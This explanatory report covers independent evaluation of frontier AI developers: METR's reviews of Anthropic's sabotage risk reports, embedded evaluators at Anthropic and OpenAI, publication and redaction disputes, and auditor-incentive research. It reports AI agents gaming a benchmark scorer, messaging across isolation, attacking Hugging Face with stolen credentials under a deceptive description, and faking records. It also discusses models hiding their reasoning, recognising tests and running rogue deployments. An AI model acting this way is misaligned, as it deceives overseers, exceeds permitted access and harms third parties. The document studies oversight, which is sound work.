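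METR began its official review on 20 August 2025 and published it on 28 October. Much of the evidence was public, including test results and Anthropic's observations of the models in use. METR also knew roughly how long a task Claude models could complete, because it had measured this earlier. It also read confidential material from Anthropic: the full text of the report, a draft critique by another team at Anthropic, samples of raw data from tests of the models' behaviour, and the internal evidence behind an earlier ruling that Opus 4 had not crossed a company threshold for autonomy.

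METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny, including that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant ability and that nobody had seen it deliberately underperform in tests. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers.

The most useful discovery came from a follow-up question. Opus 4 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic relied partly on this text to spot bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing such intentions down, the model may learn to leave them out and act on them anyway. Anthropic at first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the models. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR's questions exposed an important error without anyone inspecting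 the model's internals, but they worked because Anthropic searched honestly for the answer. A developer that wanted to mislead METR could have repeated its first reply.

METR tried to guard against misleading answers by asking to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's responses to the checklist. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR had completed only one of these interviews by publication. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but this offers limited reassurance because one employee is unlikely to have first-hand knowledge of everything on the checklist.

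METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion and with its verdict on each of the nine pathways. It had three significant and nine minor criticisms of the final version. An earlier draft of the review had contained six significant and 17 minor criticisms, many of which Anthropic had dealt with. METR's main disagreement was about concealment. It thought Opus 4 might pursue bad aims more or less by instinct, without writing about them, particularly after the training pressure that Anthropic had found. It also thought the model might recognise when it was being tested, which would make its good behaviour in tests weaker evidence than Anthropic supposed.

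METR's remaining significant criticism was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. METR observed that current systems might conceivably be capable of sabotage if the company took no precautions at all. None of these points changed METR's conclusion, largely because earlier models had given little cause for alarm and Opus 4 had such limited abilities, though the second reason weakens as models become more capable.

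METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. Anthropic used these estimates to argue that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than Claude Sonnet 3.7. The public cannot see the estimates, because Anthropic removed them from the published report. METR thought this reasonable, since the details might help competitors. Anthropic also had the right to review METR's text before publication to protect confidential information, but made no changes to it.

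METR has since reviewed two of Anthropic's reports on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) again agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible. However, it doubted that Anthropic's tests would catch every kind of bad behaviour, partly because they had already missed some minor instances. METR (2026) also agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk that the model might automate research, but rejected the argument for it. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few participants and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had judged by the report's evidence alone.

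In the second review, evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests, persuaded METR. In the sabotage review, METR was also partly reassured by the weeks Opus 4.6 had been in public use without a major incident. An auditor who has to give an opinion before release will not have this kind of evidence.

### How much access is enough?

The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, takes a narrower view of the role of outside assessors. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes their work as a complement to a company's internal safety work, not a replacement for it. Assessors may confirm the company's results, for instance by repeating its tests, or examine its claims with their own methods. They may also supply expertise the company lacks, such as knowledge of biological weapons. The company decides when to involve them and how thorough the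 assessment should be, and they receive "only the minimum information necessary", with protection for training data and model weights. The Forum says that broader auditing is outside the scope of its guidance, so its disagreement with Brundage and colleagues is partly due to their discussing different activities.

The Frontier Model Forum has good reasons for its caution. Every extra person with access to a model's weights might leak them, and a leak would itself be a serious safety failure. Internal teams also know their own systems better than outsiders do. The Forum points out that few outside organisations can yet do work that is both rigorous and secure.

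Brundage and colleagues accept that auditors must protect secrets, but want them to have access comparable to a trusted in-house engineer's. To reduce the risk of leaks, they propose background checks, working on the company's premises and dividing sensitive material among different auditors. They say that if a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

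The choice between these positions depends on who decides what an auditor needs. "The minimum necessary" is a sensible rule when somebody knows in advance what is necessary. Nobody did in METR's 2025 review, because the amount of training pressure became an issue only after METR had asked about it and Anthropic had checked. The Frontier Model Forum itself gives further reasons for more access. It acknowledges that safeguards may not work in practice the way a company's documents say they should, and that a reviewer who cannot test a system is less likely to find new ways around its safeguards.

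Deeper access does not by itself make an auditor independent. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI agents in their own work. METR assessed the companies as well as their products. It concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which AI systems run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made these deployments very hard to stop.

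The companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements. But before approving the use of its confidential information, any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR offered this option partly because it needs good relations with the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies on safety.

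## What happens when evaluators work inside an AI company?

METR found the most important problem in its 2025 review of Anthropic by asking the company a question, and then had to trust the answer. An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with access to its internal systems, can look for some answers directly. Anthropic and OpenAI both tried this in 2026, but they differed widely in what they let evaluators see and publish. In short pilot projects, METR staff also tested the systems both companies use to monitor their own agents.

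### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat the automatic scorer. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

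OpenAI let three outsiders investigate misbehaviour by AI agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and methods. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra are on METR's staff, and Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was under contract to METR. On 29 July the three agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents' reasoning was and whether the agents tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour, and set the period under investigation.

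The plan was for two days on site. For most of the investigation, the team had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team questioned how OpenAI had assembled the data and pointed out that the set was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice, and on the third visit, in mid-August, it supplied a much larger set. In total, the team spent six days on site and received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

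To check whether the new set was complete, they took a random sample of 100 messages and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the main message board. They also talked to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. But they had to request data from OpenAI rather than retrieve it themselves, and they could not question the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

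Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), far more than three people could read in six days. The team gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One of these agents left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The reading agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. One summary did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively when it used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description. Greenblatt later wrote on X that the agents' output was often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand" (quoted in Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at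 all*, 2026).

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have caught any. They thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But without AI agents, they could not have investigated an incident of this size in the time they had.

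The records may not be entirely reliable. Agents had faked entries as experiments in about 7% of the transcripts. All the fakes the team found were small and obvious, but a good enough fake might leave no trace. OpenAI also copied the message board only after agents had gained enough control of some of its systems that they could have edited the messages. The team thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board in any important way.

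The evaluators' agreement with OpenAI excluded several larger questions. They did not assess whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Nor did they judge OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or plans to prevent a repeat. The question of a wider pattern has since become more pressing. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, described the breach as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

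### The dispute over redaction

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the Hugging Face report except a general description of its scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the team had to paraphrase others. It also cut some context about how the main model was trained and used. According to a statement at the front of the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. The team also changed some of the emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

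Wijk and colleagues knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They acknowledge that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. METR took no fee for the work, though it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free model use. It would have faced the same pressure without the free use.

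In September, after the incident, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said publicly that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But as of 5 October, both companies were still privately seeking strict control over publication, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure would further reduce the supply of available evaluators, who are already scarce.

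Anthropic told Reuters that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it would keep the right to approve new evaluators' reports until they had established a working relationship. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

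The worry about secrets is legitimate, and evaluators have tried to address it. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. These measures do not remove every risk. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

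Better security would not settle the whole dispute, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, OpenAI had a commercial reason to withhold the missing context about the main model in the Hugging Face report, but how the model was trained might help to explain its behaviour. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost". More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter calling for evaluators to control their findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation.

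### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic announced a scheme that ties an evaluator's right to publish to its level of access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the first carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still redact their reports, but they can challenge the redactions in public. Those in the third have similar publication rights and employee-level access.

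SecureBio, in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards. METR is so far the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

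Customers' data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists similar categories that Anthropic may redact, including "certain" details of architecture. The first two exclusions are easy to defend, but the third could matter more because a model's architecture can affect how much of its reasoning appears as human-readable text. METR may publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

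This is a considerable improvement on the Hugging Face investigation, in which the team had to ask for each dataset. METR has since published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic in October, which nobody could determine by testing the company's public products.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. On 12 September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, went further and promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations and linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord.

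Apollo Research has the most clearly defined task. Its team of six will assess four claims about "subversion", meaning a model secretly working against its developers' intentions:

- OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
- Strong tests and attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

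The claims about tests and daily use depend heavily on the claim about hidden reasoning, because a clean record in both would be much less reassuring if a model could hide its reasoning. Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the remaining claims, and each will list the questions Apollo could not assess.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. The two have also agreed in principle on a further assessment of monitoring. Transluce has about six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot tell the public what it learns about models used only internally. A second assessment of about eight weeks, with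 broader access, is planned for early 2027.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work. He also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, and he considers such checks the main job of an embedded evaluator.

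The terms of the Hugging Face investigation, METR's work at Anthropic and Apollo's work at OpenAI differ most in how evaluators can use what they learn.

| | Hugging Face investigation | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator? | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What can it see? | Transcripts, messages and other data that OpenAI supplied | Most systems open to Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
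| Whom can it interview? | Nine researchers took part | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff approved by OpenAI; Apollo can ask for others |
| Who can redact? | OpenAI, for anything non-public except basic scope and terms | Anthropic, in narrow categories | OpenAI, for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Who can block publication? | In effect OpenAI, for non-public findings | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI, for employees' statements that Apollo cannot confirm independently |
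| Who pays? | METR took no fee, but used free credits | METR's policy is to take no fee | Apollo generally charges its clients |

In all three cases the company chose its examiner. OpenAI can often also approve the individual members of a team, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

### Talking to employees

Apollo cannot publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the system's records. Otherwise it would need OpenAI's formal confirmation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited the conclusions, but it could not report what the engineer had said.

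Requiring confirmation of an employee's statement is sensible because one employee may be mistaken. But the confirmation comes from the company, which the statement might embarrass. Some of the most useful things employees know, such as whether a manager pressed them to finish a safety test early, may also leave no record.

OpenAI also decides in advance which employees Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to staff. None could read Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to message one another. OpenAI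 replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can obtain formal statements about things they learn informally. These restrictions would matter for an AI Assurance Level, since even moderate assurance involves comparing a company's policies with what staff in several departments say.

Employees also have to feel safe talking to outside evaluators. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at OpenAI during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave, orally and without details, was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and added, "Talking to METR was my job." Korbak believed the real reason was months of warnings that OpenAI was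 losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had complained of too much contact with outside safety organisations and seemed to imply a leak of intellectual property, which Balesni denied. According to the three researchers' letter, as reported in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

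OpenAI gives a different account. In a statement printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described. The company denied that the decision had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said many of its researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations. It had earlier told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, that the three had mishandled information "outside established company procedures".

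OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private and has not disclosed what information was involved, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Even if OpenAI's account is right, its remaining staff may not know exactly what they are allowed to share, and a cautious employee's safest course is to tell evaluators less. Wang warned colleagues that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

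### Can six people examine a whole company?

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says that banks get whole teams with rotating staff and decades of established procedure, whereas six people with an employee's access will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He still considers the arrangement a real step forward, but would treat it as a pilot and see whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more enthusiastic and hoped the practice would become standard among leading developers.

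Krell's objection concerns the number of evaluators, which is hard to increase quickly. Similar teams at four companies would occupy about half of METR's full-time staff. AI agents could do more of the reading, but the Hugging Face investigation showed that their work needs a lot of checking.

OpenAI's main reply to complaints about its narrower terms is that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet. It told NPR that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time and help establish best practice. The industry has not agreed on a standard, but OpenAI had several proposals to draw on. The open letter had set out minimum conditions in September. In October METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to disclose redactions and limits on access. Anthropic had announced its terms for METR a month before OpenAI announced its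 own.

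## Would competing evaluators who are graded themselves be accurate?

Anthropic and OpenAI each chose the evaluators they gave inside access to in 2026. A company that can choose its evaluator can shop for a lenient one, and an evaluator that wants more work may gain from a reputation for leniency. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI, lists this risk because a favourable auditor can leave the public with an unjustified impression of a model's abilities and dangers. This can happen without any dishonesty. If evaluators differ in strictness and every company hires the one whose methods suit it best, the strictest evaluators will run out of clients.

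One remedy, favoured by *Outsider Oversight* (2022), is to have a regulator or accreditation body pick the auditor instead of the company, under an oversight board that could discipline auditors and make companies change them periodically. Brundage and colleagues recommend public registers of conflicts of interest, and cooling-off periods for staff who move between an auditor and a company it audits. They accept that AI may need different safeguards because so few people have the expertise. Another remedy lets companies choose their evaluators but tries to make leniency unprofitable by having the government grade evaluators and close those that do badly.

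### A market for regulation

The best-known version of this idea comes from Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and now at Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) proposed that governments create a market in which private organisations compete to regulate AI companies. This proposal differs from self-regulation because the government, not the industry, decides what regulation has to achieve.

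The government sets an outcome. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as keeping the public's confidence in road safety. It then licenses several private regulators, which may be businesses or nonprofits, if they can show that their methods achieve the outcome. Every company in the field has to hire one of them, but can switch to another. The private regulator might write rules and fine companies that break them, or build new technology, such as software that searches a fleet's driving data for risky behaviour. The government checks the results, and can suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of any regulator that misses the outcome.

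*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) applies the scheme to the danger that someone uses an advanced model to make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which every developer of such models must have a contract with a licensed testing firm. A group of experts would license firms whose work justified high confidence that a model did not make such weapons easier for terrorists to produce. At first the experts would have to judge what "high confidence" required. They would re-examine the firms often and replace this general standard with more specific requirements as they learned.

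Hadfield and Clark want a market because they think neither of the usual alternatives will work. Legislators and civil servants struggle to turn broad goals into technical requirements fast enough. Industry standards bodies have the technical knowledge, but voters never chose them to decide how much discrimination or danger is acceptable. A market would attract investors and engineers to the work of regulation, as markets already attract them to building AI.

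Private regulators in this scheme compete on price and efficiency. They are not supposed to compete on how well they protect the public, because to keep its licence each must achieve the outcome the government sets. The system's accuracy therefore depends on whether the government can tell which regulators have achieved it. If the government can't, the cheapest way for a regulator to win clients is to skimp on protecting the public.

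Hadfield and Clark know this, and cite two disasters in which governments relied on private companies and failed to supervise them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies were legally protected from claims over their errors and had no formal government oversight. The US aviation regulator let Boeing certify much of its own work before the two 737 MAX crashes, and had too little money to check that work properly.

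Fathom's version would be voluntary, whereas Hadfield and Clark would compel companies to hire a regulator. In Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a state or federal government sets safety goals and authorises independent verification organisations (IVOs), which work out how to measure whether a company has met those goals. Certified companies would get a seal of approval and possibly some protection from lawsuits, an idea that has reached several state legislatures.

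Both changes make grading more important. A company that dislikes every strict IVO can go without a certificate. If certificates bring legal protection, one from the laxest authorised IVO is worth as much to the company as one from the strictest. Fathom's account of its February 2026 workshop in Paris, *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, nevertheless predicts that competition between IVOs will drive "a race to the top on evaluations". That could happen if customers, insurers or courts could see which IVOs were accurate. Panellists at the workshop thought the market had not yet developed at scale, partly because developers' demand for independent checks was too weak.

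### What should an auditor be paid for?

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) uses game theory to study how a government should pay auditors when it cannot see directly which ones are good. Auditors in the model are either thorough, and catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, or lax, and never catch one. Thoroughness requires expensive staff and tools, so before any government payment a thorough auditor loses 1 unit of money per company, while a lax one breaks even.

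The AI companies are racing to bring a valuable product to market. A company that skips safety work moves faster but risks a disaster. If the auditor catches it, it must slow to half the speed of a safe company. Each company can see how thorough its auditor is before deciding whether to skip safety work.

The government has 1.2 units to spend per company. It could offer the money as a bounty that an auditor earns only by catching an unsafe company, or it could pay every auditor 1.2 units and take the money back from any that missed a violation. Bova and colleagues call the second scheme a "vigilant incentive". The table shows an auditor's average profit per company under each scheme.

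| How companies behave | Bounty, thorough auditor | Bounty, lax auditor | Vigilant pay, thorough auditor | Vigilant pay, lax auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Safe only if the auditor is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, auditors never earn enough to cover the extra cost of being thorough, which is 1 unit per company. Even when companies are always unsafe, a thorough auditor earns 1.2 units 60% of the time, an average of 0.72. With a bounty of 2 units, thorough auditors would make an average profit of 0.2 from each unsafe company, so more auditors would become thorough and companies would start behaving safely. Thorough auditors would then have no violations to catch and would lose 1 unit per company, however large the bounty was. They would stop checking, and companies would become unsafe again.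 The bounty fails because it rewards auditors only for catching violations, when the main benefit of a good auditor is preventing them.

Vigilant pay rewards auditors for deterring unsafe behaviour. If companies behave safely only under a thorough auditor, that auditor has missed nothing and keeps its 1.2 units, for a profit of 0.2. A lax auditor's clients misbehave, so it returns the money and earns nothing. Auditors therefore do better by being thorough, as long as the payment exceeds the extra cost of doing so. Bova and colleagues also simulated auditors and companies that gradually copy their more successful peers. In these simulations, bounties had a negligible effect on behaviour, while vigilant pay made thorough auditing common where it was needed.

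The payment formula did not make every auditor thorough. When companies are always safe, a lax auditor keeps the full payment of 1.2 units without doing any work, so auditors grow complacent and unsafe behaviour returns. Thorough auditors also lose money when companies are always unsafe, because they miss many violations even when they try hard and the formula squares their detection rate, as if an auditor had to catch both of two rival companies to keep its pay.

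Bova and colleagues warn that if auditors win future work by exposing unsafe companies, their reputation works like an unintended bounty and may tempt them to exaggerate. In the simulations, mixing the two schemes destabilised the system when bounties made up 20% of the money, but not when they made up 10%.

These results depend on strong assumptions. In the model, every company must hire an auditor and can tell a thorough one from a lax one, although the government cannot. The model has 50 companies and 50 auditors. Reducing the auditors to ten made no difference, but reducing the companies to ten weakened the benefits of vigilant pay. The model also matches companies with auditors and leaves out collusion, so no company can shop for a lenient auditor or reward one for silence. The model is a good guide to what auditors should be paid for, but it can't show that competition for clients would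 keep them accurate.

The model's most demanding assumption is that the government discovers every violation an auditor misses. If it discovered only some, lax auditors would keep their 1.2 units the rest of the time. With the model's payments, auditors would earn more by being thorough only if the government discovered more than five out of six missed violations. A government that discovered one in ten would have to pay more than ten times the extra cost of thoroughness.

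### How could a government grade evaluators?

The simplest way to grade an evaluator is to wait and see what happens to the companies it has approved. Suppose an evaluator oversees five firms, each with an independent 1% chance of a disaster every year. An evaluator that does nothing to reduce this risk still has a 95% chance of a year without a disaster (0.99⁵) and about a 60% chance of a decade without one. The government would have to wait roughly 60 years for a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster among the five firms, and a firm with an excellent evaluator might have a disaster first.

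Bova and colleagues point out that good auditing makes this problem worse, because auditors who deter unsafe behaviour leave fewer incidents to learn from. Grading evaluators by outcomes suits harms that are common and easy to count. If a fleet of self-driving cars usually has 400 minor crashes a year, chance alone would typically move the total by about 20, so a jump to 500 would stand out. Many of Hadfield and Clark's examples, such as car accidents and money laundering, are of this kind, unlike the disasters that people fear most from advanced AI.

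Another way to grade evaluators is to plant faults for them to find. The government, or a laboratory working for it, trains a model to misbehave in a known way and sends it to an evaluator as if it came from an ordinary client. Researchers have already run blind exercises of this sort on language models. Because the government knows what the fault is, it can grade the evaluator without waiting for a disaster or arguing about whether the evaluator missed anything. It also needs to send sound models, since otherwise an evaluator could get a perfect score by failing every model.

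Distinguishing better evaluators from worse ones takes more planted faults than one might expect. Suppose one evaluator finds 80% of planted faults and another finds 60%. The government would have to give each evaluator about 80 faults to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With only 20 faults each, the worse evaluator would match or beat the better one about 11% of the time. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a cheap audit costs $300,000, so if every fault needed its own audit, 80 faults would cost $24 million per evaluator. Planting several faults in one model would reduce the cost, but an evaluator who found one might then find the rest more easily, so each fault would reveal less about the evaluator's skill.

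It would also be difficult to keep the tests blind. An evaluator with five famous clients will be suspicious of a sixth that nobody has heard of, and one with white-box access might recognise a disguised model from its structure. The developers would probably have to help by hiding faults in copies of their own models, and they might be reluctant. A model trained to be dangerous could escape or reach people who would misuse it. Evaluators might also get good at finding the kinds of fault that examiners like to plant, while missing those that arise naturally.

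However, planted faults could correct a weakness in vigilant pay, which is that lax auditors keep their money when every company behaves safely because there are no faults to miss. The payments would have to rise, since thorough auditors would also miss some of the planted faults. If half of all audits contained one, and thorough auditors found 60% of them while lax auditors found none, the payment would have to be more than 3.3 times the extra cost of being thorough.

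The third option is repeat audits, in which a second team examines a random sample of the systems that the first team passed. If the second team finds a fault that anyone can reproduce, the first team clearly missed it, provided both teams examined the same version of the system with the same access. Otherwise the first team can say, perhaps correctly, that the fault appeared later. If both teams find nothing, the result is harder to interpret, because evaluators who trained in the same place and use the same tests probably have the same blind spots. Repeat audits still have the best evidence behind them, which comes from factories in western India.

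### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, because government inspections seemed to be failing. On paper, the scheme had several of the safeguards that people now recommend for AI audits. The state's pollution board certified the auditors and could decertify any who filed false reports. No audit firm could examine the same plant for more than three years in a row.

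But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the board did little to check the results. Auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), much less than it cost to take the measurements. Presumably some auditors were making the numbers up.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers persuaded the board to try. They chose about half of 473 plants at random for a new auditing system. In that group, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover an honest audit. Other plants reported paying 24,000 on average. Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.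 In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

To see how the old system was working, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the other plants. They found 29% of the auditors' readings there falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Auditors were careful not to make the plants look too clean. For particulate matter, an air pollutant, 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings.

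The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting better auditors. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report. In the year before the study, the board had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of the auditors' particulate readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

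Duflo and colleagues changed four things together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They have non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They also argue that the changes depended on each other. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have remained valuable despite the repeat visits, and without the repeat visits, plants could have bribed the auditors assigned to them. The experiment is good evidence for grading auditors, but it does not support a market in which they compete for clients, because the researchers had abolished that competition in the group that improved.

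Some of this would transfer poorly to the leading AI developers. Gujarat's auditors and the colleges measured the same pollutants with the same standard equipment, and no such equipment exists for measuring whether a model would deceive its users. There would also be far fewer audits to check. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, and the colleges could repeat hundreds of readings. If five AI developers each had one audit a year, repeating 20% of them would mean one repeat a year. Choosing evaluators at random would give little protection, because only two or three could do the work and each developer would soon know them all. The finding most likely to carry over is that the same auditors became more honest once their clients no longer controlled their income.

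### A third credit rating agency

Credit ratings show what can happen when a new competitor enters a market in which clients still pay. A rating estimates how likely a company is to repay its debts. The company usually pays for the rating and prefers a high one, which lets it borrow more cheaply. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business for decades, until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007.

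*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares the older agencies' ratings under more and less competition, using the fact that Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. It controls for lasting differences between industries and for changes that affected all industries in the same year. As Fitch's share grew, the older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded.

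The ratings also became worse at predicting defaults. In one analysis, companies with poor ratings were 7.7 times as likely as those with good ratings to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

Becker and Milbourn think competition weakened the agencies' incentive to protect their reputations. An agency that expects large future profits has a lot to lose if people stop trusting it, and competition reduces those profits. It can take many years to find out whether a rating was accurate, so an agency that becomes slightly more generous loses trust late, if at all. Shopping for lenient raters does not seem to be the explanation. Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated essentially every publicly issued corporate bond in the United States, whether or not the company paid, so a company could not escape a bad rating by going elsewhere.

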